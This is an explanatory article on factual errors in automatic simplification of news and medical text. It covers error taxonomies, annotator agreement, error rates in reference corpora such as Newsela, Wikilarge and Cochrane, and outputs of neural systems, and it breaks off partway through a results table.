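# Factual errors in automatic simplification of medical and news text

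## What automatic text simplification does and what counts as a factual error

Automatic text simplification is the use of a computer program to rewrite a text so that it is easier to read. The program takes a text meant for practised or specialist readers, such as a newspaper report or the abstract of a clinical trial, and produces a version with more common words, shorter sentences and often less detail. Researchers call the original text the source, and they disagree somewhat about how closely the simplified version has to match it. In their survey *Data-Driven Sentence Simplification*, Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia (2020) ask that a simplified text keep the main idea and approximate the original meaning. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) start from the stricter aim of making a text easier to read without changing its meaning.

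Human editors deliberately depart from the stricter aim. Alva-Manchego and colleagues describe a study of 200 Spanish news articles that trained experts had simplified for people with learning disabilities. The experts most often changed words, deleted material, inserted material and split sentences. Anyone counting the errors in a simplified text therefore has to decide which deletions and insertions count as errors.

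### The readers

The case for simplification rests on studies of particular groups. Low-literacy readers understand more when a complex sentence is split into several shorter ones. Adults with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke or head injury, understand less of a sentence as its grammar grows more complex. An eye-tracking study found that people with dyslexia read faster when words were common and understood more when words were short. Deaf children have trouble with relative clauses and the passive, and teachers of English already use simplified texts for beginners. Alva-Manchego and colleagues collect this evidence, most of which concerns how sentences are worded and doesn't test automatic simplification.

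Patients who are fluent adult readers can still struggle with text from an unfamiliar field. *Taming CATS* (2026), a paper on simplifying text to a chosen reading level, gives medical documents and government decisions as examples in its lay summary. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, note that the American Medical Association recommends writing such materials at or below a sixth-grade reading level, while analyses across medical fields put the average between eighth and fifteenth grade. These grade levels come from formulas, most often the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which adds 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence to 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word and subtracts 15.59. The formula measures only sentence and word length, so a short sentence can score well even if it is ungrammatical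 or has lost the meaning of the original.

Whether machine-made simplifications help these readers is not well established. According to the literature review in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), rigorous tests of comprehension, especially randomized ones, are uncommon. Krenn and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of simplified patient materials and found that experts had judged the results in all of them and that none had tested the results on lay readers.

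### From rules to prompts

Early simplification programs worked by rule. *Simplifying Text for Language-Impaired Readers* (Carroll, Minnen and colleagues, 1999) described a prototype that simplified articles from the *Sunderland Echo*, a local newspaper in north-east England, for people with aphasia. The prototype first labelled each word with its part of speech and worked out the structure of each sentence. It then looked for constructions that aphasic readers find hard, such as the passive in "The scheme was singled out by a recent Government report", and rewrote them in the active. Next, it looked up synonyms for each content word in WordNet, an electronic thesaurus, and kept whichever word was most frequent in English. Finally, it restored the inflections and corrected small errors such as "a apple".

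Each of these steps could fail. The parser, which analysed sentence structure, covered about 80% of general text. The lexical step chose the more common word without checking whether it suited the sentence. Shardlow (2014) found in *Out in the Open* that only 19 of 183 simplifications made by a word-replacement system of this kind were valid.

Rules for sentence structure had a related weakness, in that a program often had no way to choose when more than one rule could apply. One such rule, which appears in the thesis *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Large Language Models* (2023), looks for a noun phrase followed by a relative pronoun and more words between commas. It lets a program split "The nurse, who had worked all night, went home" into two sentences.

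Trained neural networks replaced the chain with a single step. A developer gathers pairs of sentences, each with a source and a reference, which is a human-written simplification of the source. A sequence-to-sequence network, a design that had already succeeded in machine translation, then learns to produce the reference from the source. The related-work survey in *Controllable Text Simplification with Explicit Paraphrasing* (2020) dates the change to the years after neural machine translation appeared, when researchers stopped handling deletion, splitting and word replacement separately and used one network for all three. The network learns which changes are legitimate only from the pairs, without explicit rules.

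Progress was slower in medicine because few medical texts had simplified versions for systems to learn from. Ondov, Attal and Demner-Fushman (2022), in *A survey of automated methods for biomedical text simplification*, found 32 papers describing tools or methods, of which 22 were mainly procedural and only 10 mainly neural.

Large language models (LLMs) removed that obstacle. These general text-generating models can simplify text when prompted, without special training for the task. In *Redefining Simplicity*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a very short prompt that asks the model to make a sentence easier for non-native speakers by swapping in simpler synonyms, "deleting unimportant information" and splitting long sentences. The prompt also requires that the meaning stay unaltered, but it doesn't define what counts as unimportant, so the model has to decide that for each sentence.

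Prompting a large language model to simplify text works well on the usual scores. Qiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on Wikipedia sentences using SARI, a score based on which words a system keeps, adds and deletes. GPT-4o scored 49.2, against 44.9 for the best earlier system and 45.3 for the human references. *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning, which means further training on pairs of original and simplified text. Prompted models often stayed closer to the source's meaning, though they tended to do so by copying it. Human judges, however, preferred the fine-tuned output overall.

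In patient education, LLMs now have the research almost to themselves. All 31 studies that Krenn and colleagues reviewed used them, and none dates from before 2023, although the search went back to 2019. (The reviewers had excluded rule-based systems, which explains some of this uniformity.)

### From bad grammar to fluent falsehood

Rule-based systems mostly made grammatical errors and kept the facts intact, whereas neural systems mostly write well but sometimes state things that are untrue. Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe this shift in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*. They think LLMs have made it more pronounced, because LLMs can fabricate a whole research abstract with consistent study details and imaginary citations.

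PLABA was a contest held at the Text Retrieval Conference in 2023 and 2024, in which teams entered systems that rewrote biomedical abstracts sentence by sentence and science writers rated the output. After the 2023 round the organisers dropped fluency from the ratings because, by their count, 98% of the outputs were already perfectly fluent. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own table of scores, where six of the seven systems in the first batch of ratings scored between 87 and 95 out of 100 for fluency and the seventh scored 18. The same table also has an example of the new kind of failure, in which the text is fluent but unfaithful to its source. One of the organisers' baseline systems scored 87 for fluency and 19 for faithfulness to the abstract. Part of that gap may come from the software that matched the system's sentences to the source sentences, but someone reading only the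 simplified text would have had little reason to suspect errors.

The transition was incomplete in older neural systems. Devaraj and colleagues had people label sentences from several of them, with one label reserved for gibberish. On news text, the annotators gave that label to 27% of sentences from EditNTS, a 2019 system built on a recurrent network. They gave it to under 2% of sentences from T5, which uses the newer Transformer design and was pretrained on a large body of general text. Researchers studying LLMs have largely stopped checking for this problem. None of the 31 studies that Krenn and colleagues reviewed checked the grammar of the simplified text, which the reviewers count as a gap.

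### Faithful or true

A factual error in a simplified text can be an error of faithfulness, where the text does not agree with its source, or an error of factuality, where a statement is false, whether or not the source contains it. The distinction became standard through work on summarization, in particular *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020).

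Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen as their candidate for mayor of London. The article never mentions the year of the election, but the journalist's one-sentence summary and one from a system built on the language model GPT both gave it as 2016. The year is correct but unfaithful, since nothing in the article supports it. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, where hallucination means generated content that the source does not support. The machine summary also gave Goldsmith's name as "Zac Goldwin" and his goal as becoming Labour's candidate, details that are both unfaithful and false. A simplification can also be faithful but untrue, for example if it accurately restates the abstract of a trial that reported a benefit later trials overturned.

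Maynez and colleagues further divide hallucinations by source. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse information in the document, as when a summary calls Sadiq Khan, then a candidate, a "former London mayor". Extrinsic hallucinations add information from outside the document. Most of the hallucinations they found were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were wrong, so the correct "2016" was unusual. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models generally, separating output that conflicts with world knowledge from output that conflicts with the input.

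Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether a summary may add true information that is not in the source. Their own view was that it may draw on background knowledge if the result is correct. The PLABA organisers told their raters to judge faithfulness against the abstract and to disregard general medical consensus, because they wanted to preserve the particular findings of individual studies and thought consensus was partly subjective.

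Either standard is difficult to apply consistently to simplification, because a good simplification often has to explain a term that the source leaves unexplained. If an abstract uses "duodenum" without defining it, a rater cannot check an explanation of the word against the abstract. The 2023 PLABA ratings dealt with this by using two scales. One measured whether the points made in the output matched those of the source. The other measured whether the explanations and replacements of expert terms were accurate, which a rater can judge only from outside knowledge. In 2024 the organisers merged the two into a single accuracy scale.

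Devaraj and colleagues measured faithfulness, although their title uses the word "factuality". Their annotators compared each simplified sentence with its source sentence, and nobody checked whether either was true.

### Why a summary is held to a different standard

Simplification and summarization overlap but have different goals. Summarization aims to shorten a text by leaving out what is unimportant or redundant, while simplification aims to make it easier to understand. A simplified text can be longer than its source because the writer may replace technical words with explanatory phrases and spell out what each pronoun refers to.

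A medical lay summary condenses a whole scientific article into a short paragraph and is expected to leave out most of the information. The PLABA task was closer to translation. Teams had to rewrite an abstract in plain language sentence by sentence, so that a reader could trace any statement back to its source sentence. They could split a sentence or drop one that a lay reader did not need, but they could not merge two.

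Omission is therefore hardly a fault in a summary unless it leaves out the main point. Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked only unsupported content and had no label for missing content, which an annotation scheme for simplification needs.

### Three kinds of change, graded by severity

Devaraj and colleagues examined simplification datasets and system outputs and sorted the errors they found into three categories. They illustrated each category with an invented pair of sentences.

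A deletion is information in the source that is missing from the simplified text. "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it", which omits when the purchase happened and what was bought. An insertion is information in the simplified text that is not in the source. "I went on a trip last week" becomes "I went on a trip to Alaska last week." Insertions range from a single name to a new main idea, and roughly correspond to extrinsic hallucinations in the summarization literature. A substitution is information that the simplified text alters in a way that changes the meaning. "The shelter houses 100 cats and 200 dogs" becomes "The shelter houses 200 cats and 200 dogs." An alteration can count as a substitution without directly contradicting the source.

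The authors connect the scheme to precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval. Let *S* be the set of things the source sentence conveys and *T* the set of things the simplified sentence conveys. Then

precision = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|  and  recall = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S*|.

Precision is the share of the simplified sentence that the source supports. An insertion such as "to Alaska" lowers it by enlarging *T* without adding to the overlap. Recall is the share of the source that the simplified sentence keeps, and a deletion lowers it. "I bought it" has perfect precision, since the source supports all of it, but poor recall. On a strict count, a substitution lowers both, because replacing 100 cats with 200 removes source content and adds unsupported content. Devaraj and colleagues treat substitution as a separate matter of accuracy.

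One sentence can have several of these at once, so every pair gets a severity label for each of the three categories. Level 0 means no change or a trivial one, level 1 means a nontrivial change that keeps the main idea, and level 2 means a change that loses the main idea. In any category, a label of −1 means the text is gibberish.

Devaraj and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "error" for brevity, to cover every change their scheme captures, including changes that might be acceptable in some simplification systems. The PLABA organisers found that expert writers deal with difficult terms in five ways. They substitute a common equivalent ("heart attack" for "myocardial infarction"), explain the term, generalize it ("lab test" for "nucleic acid amplification test"), add a familiar example (Parkinson's for neurodegenerative diseases), or leave it out. Under the scheme of Devaraj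 and colleagues, explanations and examples count as insertions, and omitted terms count as deletions. Generalizing a term also loses information. Only the "heart attack" example would not count as an error, because Devaraj and colleagues use "substitution" for a replacement that changes the meaning, while PLABA uses it for one that keeps the meaning. A rate of insertion or deletion "errors" therefore measures how often the content changes, and a careful human editor would have made some of those changes too.

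The severity level measures whether the main idea survived, not how much harm an error could do. A small change can preserve the main idea but reverse something a reader needs to know. When Devaraj and colleagues later created artificial errors to train an automatic detector, they graded every altered number and every negated verb as level 1. This was a rule of thumb for generating training data, and a human annotator might well have graded more harshly. Under that rule, the extra cats and a change from "the drug does relieve pain" to "the drug does not relieve pain" are both level 1 substitutions.

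Later classifications use more than three categories. Detecting and classifying errors in automatically simplified scientific text has also become a shared task, in which teams compete on the same data. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a classifier built for this task.

### How far the annotators agreed

To apply the scheme, Devaraj and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, at $10 an hour. Workers qualified by scoring at least 75% on a test of ten sentence pairs that two of the authors had labelled identically. Three qualified workers then labelled each of about 1,560 pairs of source and reference from two standard corpora, one of news and one of encyclopedia text, as well as system outputs for the same sources. The majority label in each category became the final one. If all three workers chose differently,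 the researchers left the pair out of the count for that category.

The authors report agreement in three ways.

| Category | Pairs with a majority label | Pairs with an agreed grade, where most workers saw a change | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 96% | 92% | 0.639 |
| Insertion | 96% | 77% | 0.425 |
| Substitution | 95% | 74% | 0.200 |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the annotators and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The paper uses the version for ordered grades, which treats 0 versus 2 as a worse disagreement than 0 versus 1, and places gibberish at the severe end. It describes the three values as substantial, moderate and fair.

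For substitutions, 95% of pairs have a majority label, but alpha is only 0.200. Devaraj and colleagues suggest that this is because the vast majority of substitution labels are 0, and simple arithmetic supports their explanation. Suppose that 95% of labels are 0 and the rest are 1. Two labels drawn at random would then differ only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). An alpha of 0.2 means that annotators disagree four-fifths as often as that, on 7.6% of pairs, so they get a low score despite agreeing more than 92% of the time.

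This explains the low value, but the disagreement still limits how the substitution labels can be used. Under the same assumptions, when one annotator marks a substitution, a second annotator marks it too only about a quarter of the time. For deletion, an alpha of 0.639 implies about 82% if the labels split evenly between 0 and 1. So the workers largely agreed on which sentences had lost information, but agreed much less on which ones had altered it. Deletion rates from this study can be compared across corpora or systems, but differences of two or three percentage points between substitution rates are weak evidence of a real difference. The reliability of insertion rates is somewhere in between.

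The majority rule also makes the published error rates somewhat too low, even if the word "error" makes them sound worse than they are. An error that only one worker in three notices becomes a 0, which matters most for subtle alterations. Pairs without a majority label are discarded, although at least two workers saw a change in each of them, since three different labels can include at most one 0. This excluded about a quarter of the pairs where most workers saw a substitution, and nearly as large a share for insertion.

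## Errors in the human-written simplifications that systems learn from

A neural simplification system learns from human-written references, so it also learns from whatever the writers left out, added or got wrong. Developers usually score the system against references from the same corpus, which makes such errors easy to overlook. Research on general English text has relied mainly on two corpora, Newsela for news and WikiLarge for encyclopedia text. Devaraj and colleagues graded references from both.

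### Newsela and Wikilarge

Editors at Newsela, a company that produces reading materials for schools, rewrote each of 1,130 news articles four times, each time for younger children. Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles turned the results into a research corpus in *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research* (2015). The original articles average 1,152 words, in sentences of about 23 words. The simplest versions average 676 words, in sentences of about 12, and nearly half of the originals' vocabulary never appears in them. According to *Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024), researchers often regard Newsela as the gold standard for simplifying whole documents, although they need a licence to use it.

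The editors rewrote articles and kept no record of which new sentence came from which old one. Xu and colleagues matched the sentences afterwards with a program. It compares a sentence with those in the next harder version and picks the one with the highest similarity, which it calculates as

similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

where *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two sentences, reduced to their dictionary forms. The program discards pairs that score below 0.40, or below 0.20 if the editor had split the sentence. It then links the matches across all five versions.

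A sentence's meaning can change considerably over four rewrites. One source sentence in the corpus reports that slightly more fourth-graders nationwide are "reading proficiently" than a decade ago. In the next version, fourth-graders "in most states" are better readers. Two versions later, the claim is about "most fourth-graders", and in the simplest version it is just about "fourth-graders". Through these small steps, a modest rise in the share of proficient children becomes an improvement in children generally. The source sentence also says that only a third of them read well, which eventually becomes "few".

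*Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Lapata, 2017) introduced WikiLarge, a set of 296,402 training pairs. It merges three earlier collections of sentence pairs from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, an edition for children and people learning English. Volunteers write the simple edition without detailed guidelines, and they seldom do it by rewriting the regular article from start to finish, so a program that looks for matching sentences often has no true match to find.

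Xu and colleagues checked 200 random pairs from one of the three collections. In 17% of them, the two sentences had different meanings or only partly overlapped. For example, the program had paired a sentence about the notation of soprano ranges with one about how people play the xylophone. In another 33%, the second sentence was no simpler than the first. The remaining half were real simplifications, but some of those lost information. In one pair, the original sentence says that adult Muslims must pray five times daily, "with exceptions for the infirm", and the simplified sentence omits the exception. Xu and colleagues used this pair to illustrate a real simplification, but under the scheme of Devaraj and colleagues it contains a deletion.

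### The error rates

Devaraj and colleagues annotated 400 pairs each from Newsela's validation and test sets, using only the simplest of the four rewritten versions. From Wikilarge they took 400 validation pairs and all 359 test pairs. Their percentages for the test sets follow, with severity levels as defined earlier.

| Change | Corpus | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
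| Deletion | Newsela | 15.8 | 40.8 | 42.9 | 0.5 |
| Deletion | Wikilarge | 76.2 | 18.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Insertion | Newsela | 68.2 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| Insertion | Wikilarge | 91.1 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Substitution | Newsela | 94.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Substitution | Wikilarge | 90.1 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

In Newsela, 83.7% of the simplified sentences lose nontrivial information and 42.9% lose the main idea, compared with 21.5% and 3.5% in Wikilarge. Insertions are also more common in Newsela, where one sentence in nine adds material that changes the main idea, against a single pair (0.3%) in Wikilarge. Substitutions are rare in both corpora, and the annotators agreed too little on them for the small difference to mean much.

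The Newsela figures come from the most heavily cut part of that corpus. Systems also train on its milder rewrites, which presumably lose less. The test pairs may also come from very few articles. Zhang and Lapata's test set consists of the last 30 articles, and the corpus that Devaraj and colleagues describe has the same total size, about 96,000 pairs. If they used that split, the habits of a few editors could have noticeably changed the percentages, but could hardly have produced the whole gap in deletions between the two corpora.

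The Wikilarge figures, by contrast, probably understate the errors in the training data. The training pairs came from automatic matching, but Zhang and Lapata took their test sentences from a separate set in which crowd workers had written eight simplifications of each source sentence. Xu's description of the released files also lists a Simple English Wikipedia sentence for each source. Devaraj and colleagues do not specify which versions they graded, but they mention filtering "noisy alignments" out of the test set, which suggests the Wikipedia sentences. Either way, the graded pairs look cleaner than the training data. If 17% of the training pairs are mismatched, as in the collection that Xu and colleagues checked, then far more than 3.5% of them should have lost the main idea.

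### Shortening and rewording

The more a writer shortened a sentence, the more serious the deletion tended to be. Devaraj and colleagues measured the change in length and the normalized edit distance for each pair. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, normalized to a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The means for each severity level are below.

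| Change | Corpus | Length change at levels 0 / 1 / 2 | Edit distance at levels 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Newsela | +1.5% / −34.8% / −49.6% | 0.34 / 0.46 / 0.53 |
| Deletion | Wikilarge | +2.8% / −22.3% / −35.9% | 0.19 / 0.35 / 0.39 |
| Insertion | Newsela | −39.4% / −19.0% / −38.3% | 0.41 / 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Insertion | Wikilarge | −5.0% / +22.4% / +7.1% | 0.20 / 0.55 / 0.58 |

Sentences that lost nothing important stayed about as long as their sources, while Newsela sentences that lost their main idea were about half as long. Insertions are less closely tied to length. A Newsela sentence with a level 2 insertion is typically much shorter than its source, because the editor cut one thing and added another. More severe deletions and insertions both come with more rewording. Devaraj and colleagues conclude that shortening and rewording can help readers but reduce accuracy when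 writers take them too far.

These averages can't identify individual bad pairs. In Newsela, the length changes at deletion levels 1 and 2 have standard deviations of about 23 percentage points, but their means differ by only 15 points. Many sentences that lost half their length kept the main idea, and some that lost very little did not.

### Recurring patterns

The mildest deletions remove details but keep the main point. One Newsela source says that the singer Curtis Mayfield made a string of records with a message and names two of them. The simplified sentence mentions the records but omits their titles, which is a level 1 deletion.

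Level 2 deletions often come from dropping the main clause and keeping only a side clause. One source sentence quotes Josh Updike, creative director of Rethink Leisure & Entertainment, as saying that nobody can know what a sausage costs to make without knowing how to make it, and ends by mentioning that the firm has projects in China and elsewhere in Asia. The simplified version omits the quotation, which was the point of the sentence, and reads, "The company is working on several projects in China and Asia."

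Leaving out a few words can do as much damage. One source sentence in Wikilarge comes from a licence that lets people add short cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omits those four words, a tenth of the source, and so appears to allow additions to the unmodified version, which the source implicitly forbids. Because of cases like this, length is an unreliable warning sign of errors.

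Wikilarge had too few insertions to show any pattern, but Newsela showed several. Editors began sentences with phrases such as "experts said" when the source mentioned no expert, which makes a reporter's own statement seem backed by an authority. They also added indications of time. One source says that two parents could not afford their son's university classes in Austin, and the simplified sentence begins "When he grew up". Devaraj and colleagues graded this insertion as level 1.

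Other insertions make a statement more specific. One source sentence calls Mutanabbi Street, in Baghdad, "a hotbed of dissent", and the simplified sentence calls it a place "where protest marches are held". The editor presumably wanted to replace the metaphor with something a child could picture. However, dissent can consist of talk and books, and the source sentence doesn't mention marches, so the annotators rated the insertion level 2.

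### Details that move to another sentence

Some of these changes count as errors only in a sentence-by-sentence comparison. Newsela's editors rewrote whole articles, so they could move a detail into the sentence before or after. The side clause about China that became its own sentence seems to be an example, because "the company" makes sense only if an earlier sentence has introduced the firm. The article may well have kept the quotation too. The phrase "When he grew up" could also have come from a neighbouring sentence in the source. Devaraj and colleagues point out that such moves preserve information in the document but cause problems at the sentence level.

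They did not count how many of the missing details turned up nearby, but changes in length give a rough idea of how many could have. The annotated Newsela sentences shrank by about 35% on average, weighting the mean length change at each level by its share of pairs. Whole articles shrank by 41% between the original and the simplest version. If editors had mostly moved details to new sentences, the articles should have shrunk less than the matched sentences did. Sentences without a deletion did not get shorter at all, so shortening in this corpus usually goes with lost information. This comparison counts words instead of facts, and it sets 400 pairs against all 1,130 articles. Even so, it suggests that a child reading the simplest version misses a good deal of the original, and that the 83.7% figure overstates the loss.

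Editors sometimes remove a sentence altogether, a choice that *Discourse Level Factors for Sentence Deletion in Text Simplification* (2019) examines in Newsela. Grading sentence pairs also misses these losses, because a removed sentence has no counterpart in the simplified article.

A system that learns from single sentences cannot tell a detail that moved from a detail that disappeared. Zhang and Lapata describe the usual training method. Given a source sentence *X*, the network assigns a probability to a reference *Y* by multiplying together the probabilities of its words, each conditional on *X* and on the words before it:

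*P*(*Y* | *X*) = ∏ *P*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *X*).

Training makes the network more likely to produce the references. If *X* contains Updike's quotation and *Y* does not, the network becomes more likely to omit similar quotations. Another sentence in the real article may have carried the quotation, but that sentence isn't part of the pair, so the network doesn't learn to move the quotation there. When someone runs the system on a new article one sentence at a time, similar quotations go missing.

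Insertions work in a similar way. Nothing in the source sentence supports phrases like "When he grew up" or "experts said", so the network cannot learn to derive them from the source. It can only learn that they are common in simplified text and produce them when they are likely in context. Insertions that are harmless when a human editor makes them can therefore train the system to add unsupported information.

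Systems also learn from these references to copy the source. Zhang and Lapata found that 73% of the words in Newsela references, and 83% in the Wikipedia corpora, are copied from the source. An ordinary network trained on such pairs often repeated the source with only trivial changes. The error rate of the references is therefore a poor predictor of any particular system's error rate.

### Cochrane abstracts and their summaries

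In medicine, the main source of reference simplifications is Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews. Each review gathers and assesses all the studies on a health question, and has both a technical abstract and a plain language summary. *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* (2021) reports that, under Cochrane's standards, "most readers without a university education" should be able to understand the summary. *Automated Lay Language Summarization of Biomedical Scientific Reviews* (2020) reports that review authors have had to supply these summaries since 2015, and that trained Cochrane staff wrote them before then.

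Review authors write the summary from the full review, not the abstract, as Bakker and Kamps point out in *Section-level Simplification of Biomedical Abstracts* (2025). A summary can therefore contain a fact from the review that is missing from the abstract. For a system that learns to turn abstracts into summaries, that fact is an insertion. *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* (2023) describes the abstracts and summaries as comparable but not parallel.

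Bakker and Kamps ran a sentence-matching program on 22 pairs of abstracts and summaries, and it found no match in the abstract for 161 of the 323 summary sentences. The true share of unsupported sentences is probably below half, because the program must have missed some matches. The matches it did find were not always right either. When Bakker and Kamps used them to assign summary sentences to sections of the abstract, the result agreed with a human annotator for 128 of 162 sentences. Much of the unmatched material is background. By the annotator's count, 108 of the summary sentences explain the condition or the treatment, almost as many as report results, and readers without medical training need them. The abstracts are still longer, with 25 sentences on average against about 15 for the summaries.

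Researchers have dealt with the mismatch by discarding text. *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* kept only the results and conclusions, where abstract and summary tend to cover the same ground, which left 4,459 pairs. The MultiCochrane corpus, introduced in *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts*, starts from 7,755 pairs. Annotators matched the sentences of 101 pairs by hand, and a program matched the rest. A filter then selected the most similar sentences, so the references contained more text copied from their sources.

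A third corpus, Cochrane-auto, is stricter and keeps only matching paragraphs and sentences. Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1*, used it for a shared task and processed 217 new Cochrane reviews in the same way to test the entries. Only 37 remained after matching. For one of these, a review of programmes for improving stroke care, the original summary opens by explaining what such programmes are for and closes with the date of the literature search, but the matched version omits both. The abstract supports more of the matched version, which makes it a cleaner reference, but a system trained on such summaries has fewer explanations to learn from.

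Strict matching doesn't prevent deletions. Bakker and colleagues reproduce a pair of paragraphs from Cochrane-auto about fifteen trials of treatments for wrist fractures. The abstract says the trials had weaknesses, including a lack of allocation concealment, which means that the staff enrolling patients could have known which treatment the next patient would get. The simplified paragraph describes the trials and how much they varied but doesn't mention the weaknesses. As with Newsela, the missing information may appear elsewhere in the simplified text. Here, though, it affects how far a patient should trust the result.

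Some Cochrane summaries contain plain mistakes. To illustrate their method, Bakker and Kamps print the shortest abstract in their test set along with its summary. The review compares blunt with sharp surgical needles. In four studies, blunt needles reduced needle stick injuries, with a relative risk of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.68). Subtracting these figures from 1 gives a 69% reduction in risk, with an interval of 32% to 86%. The summary gives the reduction as 69% but the interval as "14% to 68%". Whoever wrote it converted the main figure but not the limits, so the interval doesn't include the estimate. The same summary converts the figures for glove perforations correctly.

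That summary's conclusion also goes further than the abstract. The abstract says blunt needles reduce the risk of exposure to blood and bodily fluids, while the summary says they reduce the risk of "contracting infectious diseases". The trials counted needle stick injuries and holes in gloves, and the abstract reports no infections. One summary is not enough to estimate an error rate, but Bakker and Kamps did not pick this one for its errors. Devaraj and colleagues did not grade any Cochrane summaries with their scheme, because their small medical sample consisted of system outputs.

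### References written for the purpose

*A Dataset for Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts* (2022), which introduced the original PLABA dataset, had people write new references because the Cochrane corpora then available did not match abstracts and summaries sentence by sentence. Biomedical experts wrote 921 adaptations of 750 abstracts, which were chosen to answer 75 questions from consumers. For the 2023 contest, Ondov and colleagues added 400 abstracts with four adaptations of each. Three of the organizers each adapted all 400, and contracted science writers shared the fourth set. The writers were allowed to drop sentences but rarely did.

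The organizers then had science writing experts rate these human adaptations alongside the system outputs, without telling them which was which. The raters scored three sentences from each of 40 abstracts, giving each 0, 50 or 100 points for completeness, meaning how much of the source it kept, and for faithfulness. The human versions averaged 96.2 for completeness and 96.3 for faithfulness, so between about 4% and 7% of the sentences had a fault in faithfulness, depending on whether the faults were complete or partial. The best of the four human sets scored 99.2 for faithfulness, equivalent to one completely unfaithful sentence or two partly unfaithful ones out of about 120. The worst scored 93.2, equivalent to about eight completely unfaithful sentences or sixteen partly unfaithful ones.

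These ratings and the severity levels use different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly. But the difference between the corpora is too large for the scales to explain, since PLABA keeps nearly everything and Newsela loses the main idea in 43% of sentences. The corpora differ most in the task their writers were given. Newsela's editors had to produce an article that a young child could read, while PLABA's writers had to account for every sentence of an abstract. Purpose-written references are expensive, however, and PLABA has 921 adapted abstracts for training, while Newsela has about 94,000 sentence pairs.

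Even careful writers may have had to trade accuracy against simplicity. The set of adaptations rated highest for accuracy (99.2) was rated lowest for simplicity (89.6), and the set rated highest for simplicity (97.3) was rated lowest for accuracy (93.0). The other two sets fit this pattern less well, since one scored higher than the other on both scales, and four sets are too few to show whether the trade-off is real.

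## Errors made by neural systems on news and encyclopedia text

A system trained on these references can reproduce their errors and make new ones. To separate the two, Devaraj and colleagues graded the output of five trained systems on source sentences from Newsela and Wikilarge, using the same severity levels they had used for the references.

### Five trained systems

Dress, the system that Zhang and Lapata introduced in 2017, consists of two recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary of the words so far. One network reads the source and the other writes the simplified sentence. After training them to imitate the references, Zhang and Lapata continued with a reward for each finished sentence:

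reward = simplicity + 0.25 × relevance + 0.5 × fluency.

Simplicity is a variant of SARI. Relevance measures how similar the output is to the source and had a quarter of the weight of simplicity. Fluency is the probability that a language model trained on simple sentences assigns to the output.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced EditNTS, which also uses recurrent networks but predicts edits. It moves through the source from left to right and keeps each word, deletes it or adds a new word in front of it. According to one source sentence, Meissner became the second American woman to land the triple Axel "in national competition" in 2005. EditNTS deleted the year and those three words, which left a broader claim.

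Access is a Transformer trained only on simplification pairs, without pretraining. Its developers put markers called control tokens in front of each source sentence. As *(Psycho-)Linguistic Features Meet Transformer Models for Improved Explainable and Controllable Text Simplification* (2022) explains, a marker gives a ratio between the simplified sentence and the source, such as 0.8 for a sentence 80% as long. During training the ratio comes from the reference simplification, and afterwards the user chooses it. Other markers set how much of the wording changes, how common the words are and how complex the grammar is.

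ControlTS, the system from *Controllable Text Simplification with Explicit Paraphrasing*, uses grammatical rules to produce several candidate simplifications, then rewords them with a paraphrasing model based on BERT, a pretrained language model.

The fifth system is T5, a pretrained Transformer with about 220 million parameters. Devaraj and colleagues fine-tuned it themselves on each corpus. They put the instruction "summarize:" before every source sentence because summarization was the T5 pretraining task closest to simplification.

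### The error rates

The table gives the percentage of outputs at severity levels 1 and 2. Access and ControlTS have results only for Wikilarge.

| System | Corpus | Deletion, level 1 / 2 | Insertion, level 1 / 2 | Substitution, level 1 / 2 | Gibberish (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dress | Wikilarge | 24.6 / 26.2 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 4.1 / 4.9 | 7 |
| Dress | Newsela | 29.2 / 32.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 6.5 / 15.9 | 10 |
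| EditNTS | Wikilarge | 24.2 / 20.8 | 4.9 / 0.8 | 4.1 / 7.4 | 0 |
| EditNTS | Newsela | 19.0 / 44.2 | 0.7 / 2.7 | 2.1 / 6.2 | 27 |
| Access | Wikilarge | 34.9 / 5.7 | 8.2 / 0.9 | 18.6 / 8.2 | 2 |
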